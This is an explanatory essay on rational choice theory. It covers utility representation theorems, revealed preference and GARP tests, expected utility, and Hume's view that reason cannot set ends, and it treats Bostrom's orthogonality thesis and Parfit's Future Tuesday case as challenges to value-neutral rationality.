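# Rational choice as utility maximisation, and what it implies about an agent's values

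## How economists define a rational choice

Most of economics rests on rational choice theory, an account of how agents make decisions. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a machine. It compares its options and takes one that it ranks at least as high as every other. The choice is rational if the comparisons behind it are consistent with each other. A utility function represents such a ranking in numbers. This outline does not mention money, pleasure or self-interest, and economists often conclude that the theory is neutral between values, so that a miser and a saint could satisfy it equally well.

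Philosophers and economists disagree about whether rationality limits what an agent can value, and have given several incompatible answers. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "consistent" and "utility" to mean different things, so this section develops both concepts step by step.

### Ranking the options

Suppose a shopper, Jill, likes bread best, then a banana and a pineapple equally, then carrots, and an apple least. The shop has sold out of bread, so Jill takes the banana. This example is lightly adapted from Hausman's *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a philosopher's guide to the models economists use.

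Economists use the term "feasible set" for the options open to an agent when it chooses. Bread is in Jill's preference ranking but not in her feasible set. Economists deliberately separate the two because an empty shelf or a higher price changes what she can have without changing her preferences. An option is also meant to be a full description of what the agent would get, so beer after mowing the lawn and beer at breakfast are different options, and an agent may rank them far apart.

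The basic comparison is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when x is at least as preferred as y. The agent strictly prefers x to y, written x ≻ y, if x ≽ y holds and y ≽ x does not. It is indifferent between them if both hold. The theory then has two central axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x, or both.
- Transitivity: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

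A rational choice from a feasible set is an option x in the set such that x ≽ y for every y in it. Without the axioms, there may be no such option. If Jill preferred the banana to the carrots, the carrots to the apple and the apple to the banana, then no option on a shelf holding just those three would meet this definition. The same is true of a shelf holding just two items that she cannot compare. With both axioms, every finite feasible set has at least one best option, and if several tie, she may choose any of them.

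For a finite set of options, the two axioms are also exactly what one needs to represent a ranking with numbers. The following proof is a slightly fuller version of Hausman's, which uses a sheet of lined paper. In the top row, Jill writes every option to which she strictly prefers nothing. There must be at least one. If she starts from any option and keeps moving to one she strictly prefers, transitivity stops her from ever returning to an option she has left, so she must eventually run out of options. She is indifferent between any two options in the top row, because completeness means that she can compare them and she strictly prefers neither. She then crosses these options off and repeats the procedure with the rest, writing each new row below the last, until none remain.

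We still need to check that Jill strictly prefers anything in a higher row to anything in a lower one. Let x be in some row and y in a lower one. When Jill wrote down x's row, y was still in the pool but was left out of the row, so she strictly prefers some z in the pool to y (z ≻ y). She strictly prefers nothing in the pool to x, so x ≽ z by completeness. By transitivity, x ≻ y. Let u(x) be the number of x's row, counting from the bottom. Then x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), so u is a utility function for Jill's preferences.

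This is the simplest example of a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. Conversely, any preferences that a utility function represents must satisfy both axioms, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

A utility function u for Jill's preferences can assign 1 to the apple, 2 to the carrots, 3 to both the banana and the pineapple, and 4 to the bread. Applying any strictly increasing function f to these numbers preserves the ranking, because f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)) exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For example, −50, 0, 7 and 1,000 would work equally well. Economists call this kind of utility ordinal. We therefore can't conclude from the first set of numbers that bread is four times as good as an apple, or that the ranks are equally far apart, since neither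 is true of the second set, which represents the same preferences.

Utility here is a number that shows where an option ranks in an agent's preferences. The banana has a higher utility than the carrots because Jill prefers it, for whatever reason. In Hausman's words, utility is "not something people seek or accumulate", and calling people utility maximisers only means that they rank no feasible option above the one they choose. If Jill were shopping for a hungry stranger and going by the stranger's tastes, her sheet of paper could look exactly the same.

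### From pleasure to rank

The word "utility" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. In 1789, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham defined utility in terms of pleasure and pain, which he thought one could measure and add up. In *Rationality*, Blume and Easley (2007) trace how economists gradually dropped the psychology. Jevons, Menger and Walras made utility maximisation central to economics in the 1870s. Over the half-century after 1892, beginning with Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto, economists came to see that a consumer's demand depends only on how the consumer ranks bundles of goods, so the amounts of pleasure made no difference to the predictions.

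In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of behaviour as a relation between ends and scarce means that have alternative uses, whatever the ends may be. Earlier writers had confined the subject to the causes of material welfare. Robbins answered them with the example of Robinson Crusoe, who pursues material welfare when he digs potatoes but not when he talks to his parrot. Robbins argued that the conversation would have an economic side if Crusoe came home and talked to the parrot on stage for a living, and that it has one even on the island, because he has only twenty-four hours in the day to divide between the two activities.

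On this view, the theory requires only that people rank the uses of what they have. Robbins admitted that Jevons and Edgeworth had presented their work as a theory of pleasure, but he thought the hedonism incidental, because Menger's school in Vienna had built a parallel theory without it. He left the question of why people rank things as they do to psychologists. Economic agents could be "pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics, pure sensualists" or, more probably, mixtures of all these. Someone who buys from a baker out of concern for the baker's happiness, even though a competitor is cheaper, fits the theory without adjustment.

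Robbins's rankings were still mental. Paul Samuelson proposed to start from purchases, which an observer can see, unlike preferences. In a 1938 paper quoted by Blume and Easley, he aimed at a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". An agent that takes x when it could have had y reveals that it weakly prefers x to y. A ranking inferred from choices, or defined by them, is called a revealed preference. Historians dispute how radical Samuelson meant to be. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that Samuelson was advocating ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, and that the usual picture of him as a young behaviourist trying to abolish utility is misleading.

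The programme needs a consistency condition that refers only to choices, and Samuelson proposed the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its general form, the axiom requires that if an agent ever chooses x from a set that also contains y, it never chooses y while rejecting x from any set that contains both. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Theory of Choice* state the theorem that, when there are finitely many options, some preference ranking represents the agent's choices if and only if those choices satisfy the weak axiom.

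Transitivity follows from the weak axiom, so we do not need to assume it separately. Suppose the agent has chosen x when y was available, and y when z was available. Now suppose it is offered all three. If it is willing to take z, the weak axiom implies that it is also willing to take y, and if it is willing to take y, it is also willing to take x. It is willing to take at least one of the three, so it must be willing to take x. Since z is also available, x ranks at least as high as z. The argument assumes that we know what the agent would choose from every set of two or three options.

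Theories of consumer demand usually allow infinitely many bundles of goods. The method of rows fails there, because some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function that represents them. Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a complete and transitive ranking has a continuous utility function if a small enough change to either of two bundles never reverses a strict preference between them.

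Hausman thinks choices cannot define preferences. In his example, Romeo poisons himself because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only drugged and he could have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would have preferred death to eloping, even though he didn't know eloping was possible. One can infer preferences from choices only by making assumptions about what the agent believes.

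Blume and Easley raise an objection that applies even to a perfectly informed agent. If a preference ranking only redescribes the choices an agent makes from certain feasible sets, it gives no grounds for predicting what the agent will choose from a new one. Economists make such predictions constantly, so in practice they treat preferences as lasting states of the agent. Both objections seem right as criticisms of the definition, but they don't affect the mathematics, and revealed preference remains very useful for testing whether one stable ranking could account for a set of choices.

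### Testing a record of purchases

Real data usually consist of a few purchases an agent made at different prices, not what it would choose from every possible set. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) is a test for such data.

Suppose an agent buys bundle x at prices p, where a bundle lists an amount of each good. If another bundle y would have cost no more at those prices, the agent has directly revealed a weak preference for x over y. If y would have cost less, the preference is strict. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles that include a strict preference. If a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y, the agent must not have bought y when x was cheaper.

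Take two goods and two purchases.

| Prices | Bundle bought | What it cost | What the other bundle would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion the agent bought (4, 2), though it could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left over. Spending that 2 as well would have bought more of both goods, for instance (2.5, 5), which costs exactly 10. So if the agent was choosing the best bundle it could afford, and if more of both goods is better, it ranks (4, 2) at least as high as (2.5, 5) and therefore strictly above (2, 4). By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that it ranks (2, 4) strictly above (4, 2). The agent buys more of whichever good has become more expensive, and no utility function that rises with the amounts of both goods fits both purchases.

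It is easy to see that a utility maximiser of this sort passes the test. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that passing is also enough. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a modern statement of his theorem. For any finite record of purchases, these three conditions are equivalent:

- The record satisfies GARP.
- Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function ranks each bundle the agent bought at least as high as everything else it could then afford.
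- For each purchase t there are a number Uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ such that Uˢ ≤ Uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t.

The dot in the last condition stands for total cost, so pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is how much more bundle s would have cost than bundle t at the prices of occasion t. Because these inequalities are linear, a computer can check even a long record quickly. In the example, both cost differences are 8 − 10 = −2, so the inequalities become U¹ ≤ U² − 2λ² and U² ≤ U¹ − 2λ¹. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

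Now suppose the agent had bought (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1) and (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2), spending 10 each time and favouring the cheaper good. Each bundle would have cost 12.5 on the other occasion, which is over the budget, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles and the record passes. The numbers U¹ = U² = 0 and λ¹ = λ² = 1 satisfy the inequalities, and Afriat's method turns them into a utility function. For a units of the first good and b of the second, utility is the smaller of 2a + b − 10 and a + 2b − 10. At prices (2, 1) and a budget of 10, no affordable bundle has utility above zero, and (2.5, 5) has utility zero. The same holds for (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2).

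The theorem has content because it requires utility to increase with the goods. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without some such restriction, any record of choices fits a constant utility function, that of an agent indifferent between everything. Beyond this, the test places no restriction on what the goods are. They could be money kept and money given away, so altruists can pass.

An agent with no preferences will often pass GARP. If it picks a point at random on each of the two budget lines in the example, it fails only when it lands on a particular third of each line, so it passes eight times out of nine. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, show that passing becomes easier as the number of goods grows. In their illustration, also with two purchases, about 82% of possible behaviour satisfies GARP with two goods and about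 95% with three. If the number of purchases is fixed, and under mild conditions on prices, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. This is because an agent has to concentrate its spending on particular goods to form a cycle, and very few of the possible ways to spread a budget over hundreds of goods are concentrated enough. The result is about random spending, so real shoppers may still fail. But when a household passes on supermarket data covering many products, that is rather little evidence that it has a stable ranking.

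### Choice under risk

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what each option would bring. When it does not, a ranking of outcomes is not enough to determine its choice. For example, if Jill prefers bread to pineapple and pineapple to carrots, we cannot infer from this whether she would trade a pineapple for an even chance of bread or carrots.

The standard answer brought back utility as a measurable quantity, and, as Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, observes, it did so almost as soon as economists had got rid of it. It comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The 1947 edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* contains the proof. The objects of preference are now lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A certain outcome is a lottery that gives it probability 1. Write pL + (1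 − p)N for the lottery that leads to lottery L with probability p and to lottery N otherwise. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness, for any two lotteries.
- Transitivity, for any three.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, there is a probability p strictly between 0 and 1 at which the agent is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: for any lotteries L, M and N and any p greater than 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

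The continuity axiom says that a small enough chance of any outcome, however good or bad, can be outweighed. Hausman describes Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10 and $10 to slow death by torture. If Arlo satisfies the axiom, he would accept some tiny risk of that death to get $100 instead of $10, but refusing every such risk is not obviously irrational.

The usual argument for the independence axiom uses a coin toss. Two gambles give the same prize on tails, but the second gives a better prize on heads. An agent that chooses the second gamble does equally well on tails and better on heads, whatever the shared prize is.

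The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The proof for finitely many outcomes shows how to measure u. Jill's best outcome, bread, gets the value 1, and her worst, the apple, gets 0. The pineapple's utility is the chance of bread, with an apple otherwise, that she would find exactly as good as a pineapple for certain. Continuity guarantees that there is such a chance. If it is 60%, the pineapple's utility is 0.6. If the chance for carrots is 30%, their utility is 0.3.

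She now has a choice between a pineapple and a coin toss for bread or carrots. Independence allows one to replace the carrots with the lottery she finds equally good, a 30% chance of bread and a 70% chance of an apple. The coin toss is then equivalent to a 65% chance of bread (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), with an apple otherwise. She finds the pineapple as good as a 60% chance of bread, with an apple otherwise, and she prefers a higher chance of bread, so she should toss the coin. Averaging the utilities gives the same figures, 0.65 for the coin toss and 0.6 for the pineapple, and the same replacement works for any other lottery.

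When outcomes are uncertain, an agent's choices depend on the differences between utilities as well as their order. Suppose someone relabels Jill's outcomes, keeping their order: bread 1, pineapple 0.9, carrots 0.3, apple 0. Her ranking of certain outcomes is unchanged, but the coin toss still averages 0.65, so an agent with these utilities would choose the pineapple, at 0.9, over the coin toss. The new numbers therefore describe an agent with different preferences. The only relabellings that preserve every choice between lotteries replace u with au + b, where a is positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. These relabellings can change the zero and the unit, which are arbitrary, but they preserve comparisons between differences in utility.

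Jill's utility for bread is 0.4 higher than for pineapple, and her utility for pineapple is 0.3 higher than for carrots. The ratio of these differences, 4 to 3, stays the same under every permitted relabelling. It means that Jill is indifferent between a pineapple and a lottery that gives bread with probability 3/7 and carrots with probability 4/7.

Hausman takes differences in utility to indicate how intense a preference is. A more cautious reading is that they summarise which gambles the agent would accept, and that any link with intensity of feeling is an extra claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were modest about what their theorem showed, remarking that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate.

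Expected utility is different from expected money. A person whose whole savings are $1,000 may well refuse to stake them on a 20% chance of $10,000, even though the gamble pays $2,000 on average. This refusal is consistent with the axioms and shows only that, for this person, going from nothing to $1,000 adds more than a fifth as much utility as going from nothing to $10,000.

The theorem also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to the single lottery obtained by multiplying the probabilities through. This assumption can be hard to see in the list of axioms. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two games Peter plays. On heads he rolls a die and wins $7 for a six and $1 for anything else. On tails he draws a ball, winning $7 with probability 3/4 and losing $1 otherwise. The equivalent single lottery gives him an 11/24 chance of winning $7, a 10/24 chance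 of winning $1 and a 3/24 chance of losing $1. An agent that values the excitement of the two stages for its own sake does not fit the theorem, unless the excitement counts as part of the outcome.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known. Leonard Savage later extended the approach to cases such as horse races and elections, where the probabilities are not given. His axioms apply to preferences between acts, and from those preferences he derived both a utility function and the agent's own degrees of belief.

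### Ends and means, advice and description

The neutrality claim can now be stated more exactly in terms of instrumental rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. According to Blume and Easley, the textbook economist's picture of the mind rests on two assumptions, that agents are instrumentally rational and that what they want does not depend on what is available.

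Hausman illustrates the limits of criticism on this view with Peter, who prefers a side serving of mouse droppings to a portion of carrots. Economists have no complaint about that preference by itself. They do object if Peter also prefers being healthy to being ill and knows what mouse droppings would do to him, because the preference then fits badly with his other preferences and his beliefs.

An agent can be consistent without being instrumentally rational. It might rank all its possible actions in a transitive order that has nothing to do with what it thinks they would lead to. Such an agent still meets the requirements of ordinal utility theory. Expected utility theory connects consistency more closely to instrumental rationality, because it ranks each action by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. The value of each outcome still comes only from the agent.

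Economists use this theory for two purposes. The economist Jacob Marschak wrote in 1950 that one can take it either as an idealised approximation to what people do or "as recommendations to be followed". If a shopper prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, that is evidence against the theory as a description of shoppers, but not as advice, just as mistakes in people's sums are not evidence against arithmetic. Experiments have found systematic violations of the axioms, and Hausman reports that few economists think the axioms hold universally.

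As advice, the axioms need a different kind of support, and some have more of it than others. Hausman finds transitivity plausible as a requirement of reason because preferences involve judgments about which option is better, and "better than" is transitive. Completeness is harder to defend as a requirement of reason, since being unable to rank two options does not seem irrational. He suggests that it is instead a condition for the theory to apply, because an agent that cannot compare its options cannot choose between them on the basis of reasons.

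Blume and Easley complain that textbooks often mix the two purposes. The books defend transitivity by showing that an agent with circular preferences would accept a series of trades that left it poorer, then use transitivity as though it described real consumers. This argument relies on the reader's judgment that they would not accept such trades. Blume and Easley contrast it with the claim that traders with incoherent beliefs do badly in financial markets, a factual claim that one can check against market data.

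## The view that any consistent values are allowed

Completeness and transitivity restrict how an agent's preferences fit together, but they don't require the agent to want anything in particular. Many economists and philosophers conclude that a rational agent can have any values, as long as they are consistent. The case for this neutral view rests partly on a philosophical argument that reason cannot supply ends, and partly on the success of a method that takes people's aims as given.

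### Hume on reason and ends

The philosophical argument comes from David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume divided reasoning into two kinds. Demonstration, as in mathematics, deals with relations between ideas, and nobody acts on it alone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Reasoning about causes shows what leads to what, but this knowledge does not move us if we care about neither the cause nor the effect. In both cases, a desire or aversion moves us to act, and reasoning only directs the impulse. Hume inferred that reason cannot restrain a passion either, since only an opposing impulse could do that. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

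Hume also argued from the nature of truth. A belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but he thought a passion represents nothing. Anger, in his view, no more refers to something else than thirst or height does. The comparison looks doubtful, since people are usually angry about something, but the argument requires only the weaker claim that a desire cannot be false. A desire might still be unjustified without being false, and Hume's later critics focus on this possibility.

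Hume thought we could call a passion unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or we may act on it by inadequate means because we are wrong about cause and effect. Even then, the mistake is in the judgment rather than the passion. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious and you convince me that it is not, I stop wanting it. Where there is no such mistake, Hume saw nothing unreasonable even in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", or in choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness.

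Hume's view is more permissive than that of economics. He thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater good. His argument also gives no obvious objection to circular preferences, because a person can have them without believing anything false. An economist who follows Hume in allowing any ends therefore needs a separate argument for requiring consistency.

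### Utility without self-interest

In economics, the neutral view is mainly a working method. Gary Becker's Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), describes people as maximising welfare as they conceive it, "whether they be selfish, altruistic, loyal, spiteful, or masochistic". Becker's first major use of the method was to study racial and sexual discrimination. Economists had commonly assumed that employers care only about their workers' productivity. Becker instead allowed employers, workers and customers to have a taste for discrimination, so that a man might refuse to work under a woman even for good pay.

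Economists who treated prejudice as one more preference could draw conclusions about wages. For example, the pay gap between equally productive black and white workers could be much smaller than the prejudice behind it if enough firms could efficiently specialise in employing mainly black workers. An economist who dismissed prejudice as irrational could not have worked this out, and nothing in the analysis implies that prejudice is acceptable.

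Herbert Gintis (2005), in *Behavioral Game Theory and Contemporary Economic Theory*, called this a "thin" concept of rationality because it assumes only that preferences are consistent over an appropriate set of options. He thought "rational" was a misnomer because it suggests an agent that can give reasons for its actions, controls its emotions and looks after its own interests. Biologists have applied the same model with great success to fruit flies and spiders, though nobody supposes that these animals deliberate much. Hausman similarly concludes that, because utility only shows how an agent ranks options, rational choice theory "specifies no distinctive aims that all people must embrace".

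An agent can maximise "its own utility" without being selfish, although the phrase sounds selfish. "Own" only indicates whose ranking it is, and the agent may rank somebody else's good fortune highly. In *Social Preferences, Homo Economicus and Zoon Politikon*, Bowles and Gintis (2005) separate the axioms from Homo economicus, a character who cares only about the goods he gets and not about other people or how they treat him. They complain that economists commonly teach the two together, although the axioms do not entail the character.

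In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 with a stranger, who can accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. They play once and never learn each other's identity. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, yet Bowles and Gintis report that responders frequently reject offers below 30%. Turning down $2 is a mistake for someone who wants only money, but not for someone who would rather have nothing than accept an unfair split, because she has chosen the option she ranks higher.

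Economists can usually handle such preferences with existing tools, as the worked problems in Bowles and Chen's *Preferences, Beliefs and Behavior* (2025) illustrate. The neutral view also differs from the economics built on it, because Becker's method assumes that people look ahead and behave consistently over time, and neither assumption follows from completeness and transitivity.

### Twelve tokens

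Suppose an agent has 12 tokens to divide between itself and another person. A token is worth 1 to the agent if it keeps it, and 2 to the other person if it gives it away. If the agent gives away g tokens, it gets x = 12 − g and the other person gets y = 2g. What it should do depends on what it values:

- An agent that maximises x keeps everything, because every gift lowers x. The result, written (x, y), is (12, 0).
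- An agent that maximises the total, x + y = 12 + g, gives everything away and ends up at (0, 24).
- An agent that maximises the smaller of the two amounts, min(x, y), makes them equal. Solving 12 − g = 2g gives g = 4, so it chooses (8, 8).
- A spiteful agent that maximises x − y = 12 − 3g keeps everything, and chooses (12, 0).

Each of these agents has complete and transitive preferences, because each ranks the outcomes by assigning each a number. The selfish agent and the spiteful one make the same choice, so an observer who sees only that choice cannot tell which of them made it.

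More choices would help. Suppose the agent next divides 12 tokens between itself and another person, and each token is worth 2 if kept and 1 if given away. Then someone offers the agent 2 for itself and 10 for the other person, and if it refuses, both get nothing.

| What the agent maximises | Keep at 1, give at 2 | Keep at 2, give at 1 | Package of (2, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (12, 0) | (24, 0) | accepts |
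| x + y | (0, 24) | (24, 0) | accepts |
| min(x, y) | (8, 8) | (8, 8) | accepts |
| x − y | (12, 0) | (24, 0) | refuses |

Together, the three choices distinguish all four agents. The agent that maximises the total stops giving when giving becomes wasteful, while the equaliser gives away 8 tokens instead of 4 because each token is now worth less to the recipient. Only the spiteful agent gives up 2 to stop the other person from getting 10.

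Even so, many other values fit the first row. An agent that maximises x + y/10 cares a little about the other person but would make the same three choices as the selfish one. It would start giving only if a token were worth more than ten times as much to the other person as to itself. A longer record of choices narrows down the possible values, but a finite record generally leaves more than one.

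### Testing altruists for consistency

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran a larger version of this exercise with real money. They recruited 176 volunteers from economics courses and asked them to divide tokens between themselves and another, anonymous volunteer. One problem was to divide 60 tokens worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. The number of tokens varied from 40 to 100, and the value of a token from 1 to 4 points, with each point worth ten cents. Four sessions used eight problems and a fifth used eleven. The experimenters then picked one problem at random and paid out the division the volunteer chose.

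Since the problems varied the price of giving, Andreoni and Miller could treat the two people's payoffs as two goods and apply GARP, the consistency test for purchases. They report that over 98% of the subjects made choices consistent with utility maximisation, allowing for small violations. On a strict count, about 90% passed. Eighteen subjects violated the axioms, but for 14 of them an arbitrarily small change in their choices would have removed the violation. Andreoni and Miller counted only three subjects as seriously inconsistent, meaning that their violations would remain even if the budgets were shrunk by 5%.

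Forty of the subjects passed automatically, because a person who always keeps everything cannot violate GARP. Among the other 136, about 87% passed strictly, which is far better than chance. Andreoni and Miller simulated 50,000 subjects who picked points at random on each budget line, and 78% of them failed with eight problems and 95% with eleven. They also built artificial subjects by shuffling the real subjects' answers, and 76% of these failed with eight problems and 86% with eleven. These failure rates partly answer the charge that utility maximisation would fit any behaviour.

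The subjects differed widely in what they valued. Besides the 40 who were perfectly selfish, 25 always equalised the two payoffs and 11 gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. These three groups correspond to the first three agents in the token example and make up 43% of the sample. Andreoni and Miller sorted the rest by which of the three they most resembled. Across the whole sample, 47% were closest to the selfish pattern, 30% to the equalising one and 22% to the one that maximises the total.

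They then fitted a single formula to the subjects who matched none of the patterns exactly:

U = (a·x^ρ + (1 − a)·y^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on the person's own payoff, and ρ determines how readily they trade one payoff for the other. With ρ = 1, utility is a weighted sum of the two payoffs, and as ρ falls without limit, utility approaches min(x, y). The estimates of a were 0.76 for people who were loosely selfish, 0.65 for those who loosely equalised the payoffs and 0.58 for those who loosely maximised the total.

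Combined with the exact types, these functions implied that between 6% and 22% of players would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that the same researchers had run years earlier. About 20% had cooperated. The range is wide, but the result partly answers Blume and Easley's worry about preferences that merely redescribe past choices, because the utility functions came from one kind of decision and roughly matched behaviour in another.

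There is much less evidence on spite. In the fifth session, 34 subjects faced fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the other person, and chose what a token would be worth, from nothing to ten cents. Lowering the value reduced both people's earnings. Eight subjects lowered it at least once, mostly when they had fewer tokens than the other person. Gintis presents these choices as further support for consistent preferences, but in Andreoni and Miller's own analysis, only four of the eight fitted a well-behaved ranking, even without the assumption that people always want more for both.

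Consistency in one setting also does not imply that the same preferences will appear in another. The subjects gave away 23% on average when a token was worth the same to both people. Andreoni and Miller mention two studies with stricter anonymity in which people gave 9% and 15%. Their experiment is good evidence that people can be as consistent when they give as when they shop. It cannot show whether some consistent preferences are irrational for another reason, because the test checks only for consistency.

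### Any goal at any level of intelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a related claim about artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and another that wants as many paperclips as possible.

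The word "almost" is needed because there are a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents the orthogonality thesis as a narrower analogue of Hume's claim that reason and morality are independent. Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not rely on him. Even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a very intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or it might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. It might even be so alien that nothing in it resembles a human belief or desire.

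The economists' definition of rationality does not establish the orthogonality thesis. If an agent ranks outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, its ranking is complete and transitive, and the number of paperclips serves as a utility function. This proves that the goal is consistent, but it doesn't show whether a highly capable mind could have that goal, because an agent could rank outcomes this way and still be hopeless at making paperclips.

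Getting from consistency to orthogonality requires assuming that an agent's skill at planning is separable from its goals. There is a fairly good argument for this. A planner predicts the results of the available plans, scores them and carries out the plan with the highest score. It seems possible to replace the scoring rule without changing the prediction or search. The argument is most convincing for a machine whose designer builds the scoring rule separately from the rest. If a system acquires its goals and abilities together, the process that makes it capable might also favour certain goals, although this would not make other combinations of goals and abilities impossible.

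We also can't infer from the thesis which minds people can or will build. Bostrom says explicitly that a combination of intelligence and goals may be logically possible but not easy to engineer, even for someone who already knows how to produce the intelligence. How likely a system is to have a given goal depends on how people make it and what happens to it afterwards.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explore one way an agent's surroundings could change its goals. Suppose a machine wants Alice to cooperate and promises her a reward. Once she has cooperated, the machine would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her, so she expects it to break the promise and does not cooperate. By the standard of its original goal, the machine would do better if it could visibly rewrite its utility function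 so that it hated breaking promises, even though this means giving up part of that goal.

A machine has this reason to change its utility function only if other agents matter to it and can at least partly observe that function. A machine far more powerful than everything around it would have no such reason. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues imagine intense competition between machines of similar power, in which the survivors converge on nearly the same utility function.

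They therefore distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, and their examples count against it. The weak version, which they do not reject, is that almost any such pair can go together in some environment. Their argument is a thought experiment about machines, so it gives no estimate of how often goals would change in this way. It does show that even if a very large range of minds is possible, only a much smaller range may be likely.

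### Indifference to future Tuesdays

The most direct objection to the neutral view is that some ends are irrational in themselves, however consistently an agent pursues them. Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes. A man cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone.

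On Monday, then, this man would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a slight headache on Wednesday. He knows how much the operation will hurt and that he will mind it when it happens. His ranking on Monday is also consistent, and we can represent it with a utility function that scores a schedule higher the less pain it puts on days other than Tuesday. Neither Hume nor an economist could point to a mistake he has made, but Parfit thought his preference irrational, and most people would probably agree.

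Hume would presumably accept the case, since he had already allowed people to prefer their lesser good. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, because the orthogonality thesis needs only that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. But someone who answers in Bostrom's way is no longer defending the neutral view of rationality. If Parfit is right, a superintelligent machine could pursue an irrational goal very effectively.

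Another reply draws on a point by the philosopher Sharon Street, summarised in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that the man at different times is effectively at war with himself. On Monday he schemes to ensure that he will be in pain on Tuesday, if this will spare him pain on other days, and at midnight he begins to regret it. His behaviour would also violate Becker's assumption of consistency over time. A defender of the neutral view could therefore explain what is wrong with him without condemning his ends, but would have to require more than a consistent ranking at each moment.

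The conflict disappears if the man does not mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is having it. He then has one stable set of preferences, but he seems less clearly irrational, and it is hard to say whether he is still in agony. This suggests that the example is convincing partly because of the conflict.

The man's preference on Monday looks arbitrary even before we consider what he will think on Tuesday, so its strangeness probably does not come entirely from his later change of mind. Parfit thinks the awfulness of agony is a reason to avoid it on any day. A Humean can reply that we find the preference strange because we happen to care about our own future on every day of the week. The example does not settle who is right, since both accounts predict that we would find it absurd.

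### Whether means need required ends

Christine Korsgaard, who writes in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, criticises the part of the neutral view that seems safest, the claim that people ought to take the means to their ends. Almost everyone accepts this claim, but Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008, first published in 1997) that nothing could make it a requirement unless reason also required certain ends.

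In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001), Donald Hubin quotes the main steps of Korsgaard's argument and replies to them from a Humean position. Korsgaard argues that a principle can guide us only if we could fail to follow it. If a person's ends are whatever their conduct reveals, everyone always acts on their ends, so a principle requiring this gives no guidance. She concludes that we need some way to distinguish people's ends from what they actually pursue.

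If we define a person's ends as what the person has reason to want, we admit that there are reasons for ends. If we instead define them as what the person "really wants", then a smoker who really wants to quit but lights a cigarette anyway is irrational only if people ought to do what they really want. Korsgaard argues that this "ought" cannot come from means-end reasoning.

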